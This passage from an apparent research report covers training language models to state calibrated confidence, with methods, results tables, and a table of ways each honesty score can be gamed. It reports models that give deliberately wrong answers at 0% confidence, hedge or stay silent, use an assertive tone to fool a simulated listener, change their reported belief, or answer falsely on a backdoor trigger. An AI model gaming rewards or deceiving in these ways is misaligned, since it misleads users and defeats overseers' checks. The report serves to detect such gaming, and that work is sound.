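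The gains on trivia also appeared on science questions, tested with simulated readers, and in a task the models were not trained on, writing short biographies of 500 people. Claude 2 split the biographies into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The claims were more accurate and better calibrated than those from models trained without confidence statements. But Band and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy gain to vaguer claims, which are safer but tell the reader little. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model trained only for factual accuracy gives a birth year and dates for several jobs, while the calibrated model is "certain" only that Byrne had a profound impact on Formula One cars.

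A simpler approach asks only whether a listener accepts the answer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, took 10,000 trivia questions and had Mistral-7B, a small open model, answer each one ten times. A second copy of Mistral-7B played the listener. The researchers deleted the answer itself from each reply, so that the listener had to judge by how sure the reply sounded. They ranked the outcomes as follows:

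1. The answer is right and the listener accepts it, or it is wrong and the listener rejects it.
2. The answer is right but the listener rejects it.
3. The answer is wrong but the listener accepts it.

They then trained models on about 14,000 pairs of replies, favouring the higher-ranked reply in each pair.

Five people tested the result by accepting or rejecting answers to questions whose answers they didn't know. They accepted 31 of 37 right answers from the original Mistral-7B and 30 of 37 from the trained version. Of the other replies, they accepted 32 of 42 from the original and 17 of 41 from the trained version. The trained model misled people about half as often, although it didn't give more right answers.

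Some of this improvement probably came from the model declining to answer more often. In a larger automated test, the share of replies with no answer rose from 0.8% to 25.3%. At that rate, about 20 of the 78 replies in the human test would have contained no answer, which is more than enough to explain the 15 fewer errors accepted. But non-answers can't explain all of the method's results. In the chat version of Llama 3 70B, they rose only from 2.3% to 4.6%, while the AUROC of the simulated listener's credences rose from 0.61 to 0.70.

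### Rewards for an accurate number

The method of Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, needs no listener. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), then pays

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

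*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

As with the squared distance above, the best confidence to state is *p*. The first term also rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in them. Damani and colleagues warn that this could happen with earlier methods that rewarded only calibration. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score brings the problem back, even with the point for correctness. An answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0 when given with 0% confidence, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. By this formula, a deliberately wrong answer scores better whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with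 Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar result in experiments, where models trained on such a reward often ended up stating extremely low confidence and refusing to answer. Training the confidence statement separately from the answer avoided this.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They also tested the model on six unfamiliar question sets, including SimpleQA and one on graduate-level science.

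| | Before training | Trained for correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, unfamiliar questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar questions | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence in almost everything. RLCR corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it more than halved the calibration error to 0.21, which is still large. The model could also be confident in several contradictory answers to the same question.

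Much of the improvement on HotpotQA required only lower average confidence. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with RLCR's accuracy that stated 62% confidence for every answer would score 0.24. The rest of the gain reflects a better ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, since AUROC also rose, to 0.69.

Work from 2026 suggests that models often fall short of the formula's ideal. In mathematics tests for *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained with RLCR and similar methods mostly gave one of a handful of high, round confidence values, and RLCR almost never produced a very low one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests this is likely because a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce during training, so one that always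 says 90% or 95% can't learn that 40% would have scored higher.

During training, a model's stated confidence can also get stuck near a single value. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B for 437 steps with a reward like RLCR's. The model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. These runs were only lightly tuned, and supervised fine-tuning gave better results. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports some runs in which a smaller model's stated confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of steps even as its accuracy improved. Its written analysis often sounded highly confident even when it rated its confidence at 10 out of 100. A reader would probably have believed the words, so stated confidence and wording need separate checks.

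Other successors change what the model does with its uncertainty. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) bases its reward on the penalty marking that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Added up over all possible thresholds, this reward equals half the RLCR reward, so the two methods train the model to do much the same thing. The 2026 training runs described here don't show how the models would do on unfamiliar questions, where RLCR's error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA.

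### Training that raises commitment but not belief

Training a model on something other than honesty can also change how firmly it asserts falsehoods. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 ethically charged scenarios, with the unethical option as the target answer. They call this preference fine-tuning, though it is supervised training on chosen answers. The examples contained no instructions to deceive and no confidence ratings.

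The researchers then compared the trained model with the original on questions where both had given deceptive answers to a neutral prompt. Average commitment rose by 0.10 on DeceptionBench and 0.11 on MASK, while reported belief barely changed, though these ratings are only self-reports. The share of these answers with a commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40% on DeceptionBench and from 8% to 37% on MASK. When asked afterwards, the trained model still identified its deceptive answers as deceptive at least 95% of the time.

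Reported belief in the deceptive answers stayed low here, so an overseer could use it to catch them. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever an irrelevant trigger appeared, such as a female name. This training removed the signal in two of the models, which reported average beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers. A score that compares statements with reported belief would rate those answers as honest. If a developer used such a score as a reward, training could improve it by changing the reported belief instead of the statement.

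### Ways of gaming each score

| Way of gaming | Scores at risk | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Saying nothing | Belief misalignment | Informativeness, or the share of questions answered |
| Hedging everything | Faithfulness of wording, LACIE's ranking | How often readers accept right answers |
| Writing for the simulated listener | Any score with a simulated listener | A listener from outside the training, or human readers |
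| One average confidence for every answer | Calibration error | AUROC, or a plot of accuracy at each confidence level |
| Wrong answers at 0% confidence | Calibration-only and logarithmic rewards | Accuracy |
| Changing the reported belief | Scores based on the model's own belief | An answer key |

Silence scores zero on belief misalignment, so it does better than a true reply that the reader misunderstands. Suppose a hurried reader of Reply D ("Probably not, the placebo group improved as much") notices only the word "improved", and their belief rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Reply D then scores +0.20. It scores −0.25 with readers who understand it, so on average it would still do better than silence unless more than about 55% of readers made this mistake. But if beliefs are rounded to 0 or 1, Reply D scores zero with readers who understand it, so any risk of misreading makes silence the better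 choice. Silence is also safest with readers who already have the facts right, since their beliefs can only get worse.

Measuring informativeness reveals this. On TruthfulQA, training raised the truthfulness of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' Mistral model from 0.27 to 0.55 but lowered its informativeness from 0.99 to 0.90. That seems a good trade for a model that was so often wrong, though the truthfulness figure alone would not have shown the drop in informativeness. RLCR gives the model no reason to decline, because a refusal marked as wrong at 0% confidence earns 0 and an honest answer earns *p*² on average. A developer who wants the model to decline sometimes can reward that separately. *CalibraRL* (2026) bases the reward for declining on how often the model's other attempts at the same question were right, and gives a wrong answer at most −1, however low the model's confidence.

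LACIE's ranking counts a wrong answer that the listener rejects as much as a right one that the listener accepts, so a model that is usually wrong could do well by sounding unsure of everything. The trained Mistral model probably did not do this, since people in the human test still accepted nearly all of its right answers.

AUROC reveals when a model gives every answer the same average confidence, as it did for the model that always gave 68%. A plot of accuracy against confidence also reveals this, because all the answers fall at one point. In Band and colleagues' plots, the confidence levels were well spread out and close to the actual accuracy.

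Writing for the simulated listener is the hardest to spot, because every score that uses that listener goes up. LACIE's listener judged replies by tone, and the trained model sometimes adopted a very assertive one. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered "December", stated 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The answer was right, but a model that learned to use that tone for wrong answers could fool the same listener. A score that keeps improving with the training listener after it has levelled off with a different one is a sign of this problem.

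A second simulated listener may share the first one's weaknesses, especially if the two models had similar training, so some of the testing needs human listeners. At the earlier estimate of $170 per reply, testing 30 replies from before training and 30 from after would cost about $10,000. The developer also has to keep the results out of the reward, because otherwise the model could learn to game this test too.
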